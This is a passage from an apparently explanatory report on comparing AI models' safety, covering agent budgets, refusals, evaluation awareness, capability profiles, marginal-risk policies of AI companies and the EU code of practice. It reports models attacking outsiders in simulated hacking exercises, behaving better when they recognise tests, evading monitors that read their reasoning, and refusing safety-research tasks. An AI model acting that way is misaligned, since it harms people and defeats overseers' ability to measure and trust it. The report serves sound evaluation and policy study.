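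A hospital that buys a finished agent doesn't need to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, because it gets both. A regulator might need to, since other people could put the same model in a better scaffold.

### Unequal effort and unequal budgets

Two agents can also differ in how much work they do before the test ends. In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each one went on to attack an outsider. They usually capped runs at 200 turns, but counted the auditor's turns instead of the tested model's. In runs that reached the cap, the tested model typically took from 146 turns, for GPT-6 Astra, to 196, for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 therefore had about a third more opportunities to act than GPT-6 Astra.

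Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that in 153 of 200 runs it filled its context (the amount of text a model can work with at once) before reaching the turn limit. This happened to Opus 5 in 6 of 500 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 4.8's attack rate, which they put at 8%, could have been higher in longer runs.

One remedy is to give both systems equal budgets, but the evaluator has to decide whether to equalize turns, words, hours or money. The order may also depend on the size of the budget. Suppose two agents try the same set of hacking tasks at two levels of spending:

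| Budget per task | First agent solves | Second agent solves |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30% | 20% |
| $100 | 35% | 55% |

The first agent is more useful to a petty criminal and the second to a well-funded one. An evaluator who tests at a single budget will see only one of these rankings.

Another remedy is to test each system at its best. This suits questions about the greatest harm a system could do, but it requires evaluators to be equally skilled with both. An evaluator who has spent months learning to use one agent and a week on the other will probably understate what the second can do. Each result is also only a lower bound on ability, since someone else might get more out of the system. The gap between two lower bounds can be larger or smaller than the true gap, or can put the weaker system ahead. Evaluators can at least test at several budgets and report whether scores were still rising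 at the largest one.

### Refusing and being unable

A model may do no harm in a test because it refuses to or because it can't. The results of the 100 simulated exercises show why the distinction matters. The last column gives the share of runs in which a model stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Runs | Tried to carry out the attack | Main stated reason for stopping | Called tool results fabricated |
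|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
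| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both score zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of obstacles. It also sometimes developed and tested an attack, which Opus 5.5 never did. These reasons come from the models' own written reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues treat them as only indicative. Still, they suggest GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often if attacking were easier.

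A simple formula shows how a tie can break:

**harm rate = share of runs in which the model tries × share of tries that succeed**

Suppose one model attempts a harmful action in 2% of runs and always succeeds, while another attempts one in 40% of runs but succeeds in only 5% of those. Both have a harm rate of 2%. If better tools let the second model succeed half the time, its rate rises to 20%, while the first model's stays at 2%. The rate for the OpenAI models in the table rose from 0% to 7% to 32% as they became more capable, which fits this pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues think that fewer practical barriers might partly explain the rise.

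In a test of dangerous abilities, refusals can make a capable model look incapable, so evaluators often turn off the model's safeguards first. Anthropic notes that the institute tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its general-release models. The results describe the model without those safeguards, so a buyer can't compare them directly with results for a product that has its safeguards on.

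Refusals can also hide how a model would behave if it did the work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused the work, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less. A model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so a record of no sabotage is weaker evidence about a model that refuses often.

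When the models worked without a user, those that had refused sometimes began to comply after two or three automatic reminders. Two evaluators who differed only in how many reminders they used could therefore record different refusal rates for the same model. Reporting refusals, failed attempts and completed tasks separately makes it easier to see why two models got the same score.

### When one model recognizes the test

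*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If one model recognizes the test more often than another and behaves better as a result, the comparison will favour it.

This makes it hard to interpret the progress from Mythos 5 to the Claude models that followed it. Mythos 5 tried to carry out the attack in 60% of runs, while Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in 1% or fewer. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. The newer models may be better aligned or better at spotting a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

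Some arithmetic shows how much awareness would have to explain. Suppose Mythos 5.1 always behaves well when it recognizes a test and otherwise attacks in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did. If w is the share of runs in which it recognizes the test, then

**60% × (1 − w) = 0.3%**

and w is 99.5%. Awareness could account for the whole improvement only if Mythos 5.1 recognized the test in nearly every run. If it did so in 80% of runs, its attack rate in the rest would be 1.5%, still far below 60%.

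Evaluators can't settle the question by counting how often a model mentions a test, because it may recognize one without saying so. When the institute asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of cases, compared with 2% unprompted, though being asked may have prompted some of those answers. Comparing runs with and without stated suspicion doesn't solve the problem either, because the model may also have recognized the test in some of the runs where it stated no suspicion.

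A model can also believe that its surroundings are simulated without thinking that anyone is testing its conduct. It could then behave worse than it would in real life, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra called its tool results fabricated in 89% of runs, so the test may overstate its attack rate. The test may also understate Opus 5's rate because of evaluation awareness. Both errors would make the measured 31-point gap between the two models too large. The institute left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replayed incident because of this problem.

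An attack can do harm even if the model believes nothing is real. In the original incident, Mythos 5 said the people it was targeting were simulated, but they were real. The institute recommends treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. It also cites OpenAI's finding that one model showed such awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal use.

Newer models have the same problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects results from Anthropic's alignment audits. Anthropic's researchers examined the models' internal activity and found that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

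According to cheema, who wants Anthropic to measure this, the company gave little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The effect on a comparison could be noticeable. If Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5 were equally prone to misbehave, but never did so in transcripts where they showed this awareness, Mythos 5.2 would misbehave in 57% as many cases as it would without awareness, and Opus 5 in 68% as many. Mythos 5.2 would then appear about 16% less likely to misbehave than Opus 5.

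OpenAI reported a similar trend in November 2026 in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. That makes evaluation awareness harder to measure, because evaluators often look for it in the same reasoning.

### How the institute measures awareness

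Souly and colleagues used three measurements in their study of simulated research assistants:

- **Unprompted mentions.** Another language model searches the transcript for any mention of a test, and people check what it flags.
- **Pairwise comparison.** The model sees one transcript from a test and one from real use, and says which is the test.
- **Questioning afterwards.** When the task is over, the evaluator asks the model whether it was a test.

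Souly and colleagues also studied how models recognize that they are being tested. A model may notice an unrealistic environment, such as implausible replies from its tools, or it may find the task itself suspicious. To separate these two causes, they ran ordinary coding tasks from the institute's own work in their simulator. Most models couldn't reliably tell these transcripts from real ones, and the best was right only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models could still identify the sabotage scenarios, often because the requests were unusually sensitive.

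Making the simulator more realistic won't remove a model's suspicion when it comes from the task. Souly and colleagues point out that such suspicion matters less if the same request would make the model equally suspicious in real use, because the test would still represent that use.

Measures of test awareness can rank two models differently. When allowed to reason, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, compared with 17.1% for the pre-release Opus 4.5. But when asked to tell tests from real use, Opus 4.5 did at least as well as Sonnet 4.5, and slightly better in some settings.

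GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning as they could with the Claude models, and it wrote little while using tools. Its score of zero therefore isn't comparable with the other figures. A count of unprompted mentions can fail measurement invariance, so evaluators can't simply use it to correct a comparison between models from different companies.

### Checking the items

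Evaluators could look for test items that work differently in the two systems and remove them or analyse them separately. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, described the systematic use of such checks across model families as still at an early stage.

One obstacle is the small number of test takers. An AI benchmark often has thousands of questions but only a few dozen models answering them, while a school exam may have the reverse. *Model or Scaffold* cites a warning that 30 test takers are too few to estimate the properties of individual questions well. The suggested precaution is to simulate results for questions with known properties and check whether the analysis recovers those properties.

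Even with enough models, an evaluator can't tell from the statistics alone whether an item is faulty or reveals a real weakness. If B handles most hazards well but gives bad advice about self-harm, an analysis may flag the self-harm prompts because B does worse on them than its overall score predicts. Deleting them would make the test look more consistent but hide the weakness the hospital most needs to know about. An evaluator should remove an item only after finding a reason unrelated to safety, such as the damaged files.

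The check also misses errors that affect every prompt equally. If B recognizes the whole test and fails half as often on every prompt as it would in real use, no group of prompts will stand out, and B will look twice as safe as it is.

### Profiles instead of one ranking

When two systems have different strengths, a single ranking may hide what each does better. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose measuring each model on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field and understanding other minds. They wrote criteria for how much of each ability a task demands, from 0 for none up to 5 or more, and had a language model apply the criteria to 16,108 test questions. They then derive a model's ability on each scale from its results on questions at different levels.

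An evaluator can compare this profile with the demands of a new task to predict whether the system will succeed. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is too low. Another system with levels 1, 4, 2 and 2 would probably succeed, but would struggle with a task that demands level 4 of the third ability. Neither system is better at everything, but an evaluator can use their profiles to choose between them for a particular task.

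Zhou and colleagues built profiles for 15 language models. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason step by step gained most in areas like logic, mathematics and, surprisingly, social understanding. Predictions based on task demands were also more accurate for individual questions than those from the other methods they tried, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

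An agent's profile may have to describe a combination of parts. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) varied the model and the scaffold separately on a fixed set of tasks and estimated a profile for each pairing of a model with a test environment. These profiles could help an evaluator tell whether an agent fails because its model lacks an ability or because of the setting it works in.

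These profiles describe what a system can do, which answers only part of the hospital's question. Zhou and colleagues say that developers could add scales for tendencies that affect safety, but a model that behaves well only during tests would get a misleading profile too. Refusals and small budgets would also lower the estimated abilities. And because a profile is an absolute measure of one system, its errors can't cancel as they might in a comparison of two.

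### A model and its update

If B is a fine-tuned update of A, the two usually share their basic design and most of their training, and often a scaffold, so a badly worded prompt or an awkward tool is likely to hinder both. Two unrelated systems may have little in common besides the test. It seems reasonable to expect measurement errors to cancel more when comparing a model with its update than when comparing unrelated systems.

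For random error, the evidence supports this, including Wang's comparison of two training runs from the same starting model. But the evidence on systematic error is thin. The personality study compared only models from different companies, so it can't show whether models from the same family would have differed on fewer items. *Improving LLM Leaderboards* describes subpopulations of models. Models within a subpopulation differ only in ability, but test items work differently from one subpopulation to another. Comparisons within a model family would be safer if each family were such a subpopulation, but researchers would have to test whether it is.

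By contrast, evaluation awareness did not cancel out in comparisons of closely related models. Mythos 5.1, a revision of Mythos 5 judging by its name, suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. In the audits that cheema collected, Mythos 5.2 differed from Mythos 5.1 by 8 points, slightly more than it differed from Opus 5.5.

After fine-tuning, a model and its predecessor probably still share some errors but not others. Fine-tuning may not change how well a model reads a file or understands Norwegian, but developers often use it to change refusals, writing style and responses to dangerous situations. These changes can affect how a judge scores the answers or whether the model suspects it is being tested. Comparing an update with its predecessor is therefore most reliable for abilities that the new training left alone and least reliable for the safety behaviour that the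 developer was trying to improve.

Researchers could test this with an old model, its update and an unrelated rival. People would check a sample of each model's acceptable responses to estimate the judge's false positive rate on that model. If the old model's rate were repeatedly closer to the update's than to the rival's across many such trios, the judge's errors would cancel better when comparing related models.

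## Whether "no riskier than another model" keeps risk acceptable

Comparing a model with its predecessor can be easier than estimating the risk of either. A developer might therefore decide to release any model that is no riskier than its last one, or than a rival's. Some AI companies have similar policies, and a European code of practice relaxes several duties for models that pass such a comparison. But the rule keeps risk acceptable only if the other model's risk was acceptable. Small increases and wider use can also add up to a large increase in risk.

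### Marginal risk and its baselines

The *marginal risk* of a model is the risk it adds to a stated baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes several possible baselines: a world without AI, human performance, the models available at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

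A model's measured risk can depend more on the baseline than on which model is evaluated. Suppose criminals would carry out 20 successful cyberattacks a year without AI, the number has grown as companies released models, and one more release brings it to 30. The increase is 10 attacks a year compared with having no AI, but fewer than 10 compared with the level just before the latest release.

| Baseline | Attacks in the baseline | Added by the new model |
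|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 10 |
| Models available in 2023 | 22 | 8 |
| Those, plus the company's previous model | 26 | 4 |
| All of those, plus a competitor's similar model | 29 | 1 |

A company that uses the last baseline can truthfully call its model's contribution small, even though AI has raised the number of attacks by half.

A human baseline usually measures how well people perform a task. If nurses give dangerous advice in 3% of answers to patients' questions and assistant B does so in 2%, B is safer per answer. The hospital could still end up with more dangerous advice, because patients may ask B far more questions than they would ask a nurse.

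It makes sense to look at marginal risk because a company deciding whether to release a model can change only what that model adds. A criminal who can already find instructions with a search engine gains little from a model that repeats them. Williams and colleagues call the approach generally sensible. They also consider marginal risk easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little data.

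That last argument works better for ratios than for differences, and Williams and colleagues define marginal risk as a difference. In the earlier example of a three-step cyberattack, the experts' errors about the steps that AI didn't affect left the proportional increase unchanged, but they made the number of extra attacks as uncertain, in percentage terms, as the total number of attacks.

### At least as good as the old railway

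Other industries also judge new systems against old ones. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues explain that it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

The principle suits railways better than AI. When a new signalling system replaces an old one, about as many trains run as before, and the regulator may have decades of accident records for the old system. A new AI model is often used alongside existing models instead of replacing them, and it may attract many more users. The models it is compared with have at most a few years of records. The rail principle also compares a new system with good current practice, so risk should stay level or fall. Risk can rise if an AI company is allowed to compare its model with that of its least careful competitor instead.

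Williams and colleagues find this use of competitors unusual. They can't imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers. The closest parallel they offer is biological research, where one more laboratory studying a virus may add little risk if several others already study it. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, and AI companies mostly aren't.

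### Six companies and their competitors

By October 2025, 13 organizations had published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | How another model could affect its decisions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
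| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer had a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Might adjust security for a model whose capabilities weren't meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Treated a model as critical only if a threat would not occur without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft | Considered what its model added to available tools, including models that anyone can download |
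| Amazon | Considered what its model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

All six adopted these provisions between October 2024 and April 2025. Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a much narrower provision. It allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

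If two companies each have a model that could enable the same attack, then on a literal reading of Meta's wording neither model is critical, because the attack could still happen using the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

They describe a similar problem in law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. Five AI companies could each make the same argument about their marginal risk, and each could be right even if the total risk from all five was unacceptable.

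Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave detailed reasons for their provisions. Anthropic argued that if another developer had already created a serious danger, the extra risk from lowering its own safeguards would be "small". It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI argued that its safeguards could achieve less if there were such a rival. It said it would lower them only if it had rigorously confirmed that there was one and judged that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. It would also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

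OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the rival is weak protection by itself. Suppose its safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 51% and still keep the promise, but the share of dangerous requests that get through would rise from 5% to 49%. Most of the protection comes from the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, which is the hardest condition to check.

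### What a company would have to verify

Williams and colleagues divide the check into three steps. The company has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase total risk.

Companies find it hard to judge how risky even their own models are. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a company may have only press releases and test scores. These can exaggerate the model's abilities, and the scores may come from tests that aren't comparable. Companies can reduce this problem by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

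The second step is difficult because a developer may keep its safeguards secret, and outsiders can't detect all of them from a model's behaviour. Two developers can also get equally good results from different methods. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably judge a rival's safeguards when they seem to lack rigorous ways of evaluating their own.

If a company overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards, it will be too ready to lower its own safeguards. Competitive pressure could encourage both mistakes. Even without that bias, a company with an independent 80% chance of getting each of the three steps right would have only about a 51% chance of getting all three right.

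Whether total risk would stay the same, the third step, depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions, and they doubt all of them:

- criminals know that the rival's model can help them
- they can easily switch to it
- they gain nothing from using both models together.

A terrorist might use the best-known model without realizing that a rival's more obscure model is more dangerous. If the company behind the well-known model then lowers its safeguards, it helps someone who would never have used the rival's model. A terrorist could also get more help from two models with different strengths than from either alone.

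The argument is even weaker for accidents, such as bad health advice. One company's assistant can harm the patients who use it even if a worse one exists elsewhere, and lowering its safeguards exposes more people. The argument is also weaker for models that might escape human control, because each one adds to the total risk. If each of ten models independently had a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one would escape would be about 9.6%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

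### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in 2026

Anthropic gave more weight to what competitors do when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge, and that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

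The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, gives the full reasoning. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those recommendations alone.

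Anthropic describes its previous policy as a commitment to reduce its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels, regardless of what other developers did. The policy was less strict than that, since the 2025 version already let the company lower its safeguards in response to a rival. The person who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, and acknowledges that the company had given people a different impression.

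The new policy does not replace absolute estimates with comparisons. In each of its regular risk reports, Anthropic has to assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its marginal contribution is small. If it judges that AI poses a high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by its small share, it must also

- compare its models' capabilities and safeguards with competitors'
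- explain how this comparison affected its assessment
- set out the benefits of continuing
- describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that helps oversee the company), as well as from the chief executive.

These requirements are useful, but most concern disclosure and approval. The policy sets no level of absolute risk at which Anthropic must stop regardless of what its rivals do, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in some cases. The four extra duties apply only if Anthropic itself decides that industry-wide risk is high.

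Some of Anthropic's commitments instead use competitors to raise standards. If every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their efforts, and will delay its own models until it does. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a release. The company warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation has arisen. Williams and colleagues found the same difficulty with lowering safeguards.

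OpenAI's provision on competitors is in the marginal risk section of its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach. The company was using it in September, when *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had said it would change the framework to cover training as well as release.

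OpenAI is also moving toward absolute arguments. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, calls for structured documentation before any further large training run that rewards a model for its results. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A developer whose model is the first to reach a new level of danger has little choice but to make an absolute argument, because there is no equally capable rival to compare the model with.

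### Safe reference models in the European Union

The European Union has more detailed rules for comparing models, in a voluntary code that helps companies comply with its AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Five of the six companies in the table above have signed the code, and the sixth, Meta, isn't on the Commission's list of signatories.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the full text of the code's chapter on safety, which covers only the most advanced models. The chapter starts from absolute claims. A company must estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk it identifies, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. It may release the model only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable with a safety margin.

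A company can avoid some of the usual duties by showing that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. It makes this comparison separately for each risk. A model can serve as the reference if

1. it went on sale before the Commission published the chapter on July 10, 2025, or it has since completed the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office
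2. the company knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards
3. the company has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own. First, the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. Second, its scores on short tests of general and dangerous capabilities must be no higher than the reference's, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk. Third, the company must know of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and have no other reason to think the risk has increased. The company must also allow a wide enough safety margin, because the measurements and the information about the reference may be poor.

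| Duty | Usual rule | If the model qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Independent evaluators test the model as part of the full assessment | Not required |
| Access after release | Independent evaluators get free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required |
| Updated reports | At least every six months for a company's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
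| Public summary of the report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The company still has to assess the model itself and explain in its report to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or carry out the duties it skipped.

These rules deal with much of what worries Williams and colleagues about competitors. A company can assume it knows enough about its own models, but it can assume this about a rival's model only if it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. That probably rules out most commercial rivals. However, a separate exemption does use a competitor as the baseline, because the code doesn't require a company to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than one anyone can already download. This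 is one of the better cases for marginal risk, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model.

The rules also seem to prevent a chain of comparisons. A model released since July 2025 can become a reference only if it has completed the full assessment, so one that skipped part of it because it resembled an earlier model apparently can't serve as the reference for a later model.

The weakest part is the exemption for older reference models. A model that went on sale before July 10, 2025 can qualify as a reference without ever having had a full assessment, as long as the company has no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. The company may lack such grounds only because nobody looked for them. The most advanced models of late 2026 are unlikely to benefit from the exemption, because they would score higher than a reference that old on capability tests, but a smaller new model might.

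The test scores in the second condition also measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. Other tests could reveal a difference in behaviour, but the newer model may recognize those tests more often and behave better during them. The conditions also don't mention the number of users, which the chapter elsewhere lists as a source of risk. A company that expects many more people to use the new model would have to count that among its other reasons to think the risk has increased.

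### How small increases add up

If each model only has to be about as safe as the one before it, risk can grow steadily without any release breaking the rule. When each of n releases raises risk by a share g, the final risk is

**starting risk × (1 + g)ⁿ**

With ten releases that are each 10% riskier than the last, risk grows to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times its starting level.

| Increase per release | After 5 releases | After 10 releases | After 20 releases |
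|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 5% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| 20% | 2.5 times | 6.2 times | 38 times |

Evaluators would probably miss each 10% step. Suppose the first model fails on 2% of prompts and the second on 2.2%. Even if the second fails on every prompt the first does, which is the best case for a paired comparison, an evaluator would need about 3,900 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With separate prompts for each model, the evaluator would need about 81,000 per model. A developer who runs 1,000 prompts will almost always find no significant difference and approve the release. After ten such steps the failure rate is 5.2%, which the developer could easily distinguish from the original 2% using the same 1,000 prompts.

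Risk can also build up across companies when the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. If ten companies each lower their safeguards because the extra risk is small, nobody may notice the total increase. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog in slowly heated water and cite a warning about "risk creep" from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They also describe a faster version, in which one company abandons a safeguard and the others quickly follow to avoid falling behind.

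Wider use can raise the total number of failures even when each model is safer than the last. Suppose assistant A gets a million requests that it should refuse and fails to refuse 40,000 of them. Its replacement, B, fails half as often but gets three million such requests, so it fails on 60,000, which is 50% more than A.

Whether B has made the world less safe depends on where the other two million requests came from. If people would otherwise have sent them to an assistant as unsafe as A, B has cut the total from 120,000 failures to 60,000. If people would not have sent them to any assistant, B has added 20,000 failures. A test of the two models can't distinguish these cases, so a developer would need data on how people's use of assistants changes when a new model comes out.

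### A baseline that doesn't move

Supporters of comparison can reply that the drift comes from changing the baseline. If every release must stay within 10% of the original model's risk, the tenth release can be at most 10% riskier than the original, instead of 160% riskier. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold depends on whether a well-funded team with the model could do what would otherwise take one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

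A fixed baseline stops the drift, but it can keep risk acceptable only if somebody has shown that the baseline's own risk was acceptable. If failures are equally severe,

**harm from the new model = harm from the reference × ratio of failure rates × ratio of use**

Suppose a regulator allows 10 serious injuries a year and the reference model causes 4. A new model with half the failure rate and three times the use would cause 6, which is within the limit. If the reference model caused 8, the new model would cause 12 and the regulator should reject it, even though its failure rate and use relative to the reference model are the same as before.

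The estimate for the reference doesn't have to be exact, but its error carries over to the new model. If the best estimate is 4 injuries and the true number could be three times higher or lower, the new model's figure could be anywhere from 2 to 18, even if the evaluator knows both ratios perfectly. The further the reference is below the limit, the less this error matters.

An old model can have a record of real use, which a new one can't. If people have used the reference model 10 million times in the relevant way without a serious failure, and the company would have noticed one, the model's failure rate is probably below about 3 in 10 million. A reliable comparison would then let the company use some of that record as evidence about the new model. The rail principle works best in this situation, and it can save a great deal of testing. But the record covers only the users and purposes the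 reference model had, so ten million uses by office workers are little evidence of how a model responds to a patient in distress or a skilled attacker.

Developers also have to check that the reference model's rating is still valid. Anthropic raised its general rating for misalignment risk three weeks after assessing Claude Opus 5 by comparison with an earlier model. Under a reference-model rule, the company should respond to such a change by reviewing every model it had approved by comparison.

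A fixed baseline becomes less useful over time for deciding whether to release a model. By 2030, a company that compared each new model with those of 2023 would attribute to it a lot of help that criminals could already get elsewhere, and could still get if the company withheld the model. A competitor's model is a better baseline for the release decision, and the absolute level of risk is a better measure of whether governments should let the whole industry continue. A company can report both, as Anthropic has to do when it relies on the argument that it contributes only a small share of a high risk.

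### Grades that combine a reference with a limit

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, also combines comparative and absolute claims, but only its top grade has a fixed limit (violations in at most 0.1% of responses). The other grades depend on the ratio of a system's violation rate to a reference system's, so a system could get worse and keep its grade if the reference got worse too.

MLCommons chooses its reference from the best-scoring small open models, which helps keep the standard high. A system graded "Good" can fail up to 1.5 times as often as the reference. If MLCommons instead made such a system the new reference each time, and each one failed at that limit, the fifth replacement would fail about 7.6 times as often as the original reference. Setting a maximum failure rate for every grade would prevent this, however often the reference failed.

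Evaluators must be able to check such a limit. To show with 95% confidence that a system's violation rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 representative prompts with no violations, and a judge that almost never raises a false alarm. A looser limit for the lower grades would take far fewer prompts to test.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, has a leaderboard that ranks safeguards by the cost of defeating them, so readers can also interpret each result without comparing it to the others.

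A buyer can make a similar rule by setting a maximum failure rate and choosing the best model that meets it. The Norwegian agency that compared Borealis with Gemma 3 could have ruled out any model that failed critically in more than 5% of conversations. The 27-billion-parameter Borealis beat Gemma 3 overall but failed critically in 15.3% of conversations, so the agency would have bought neither model.
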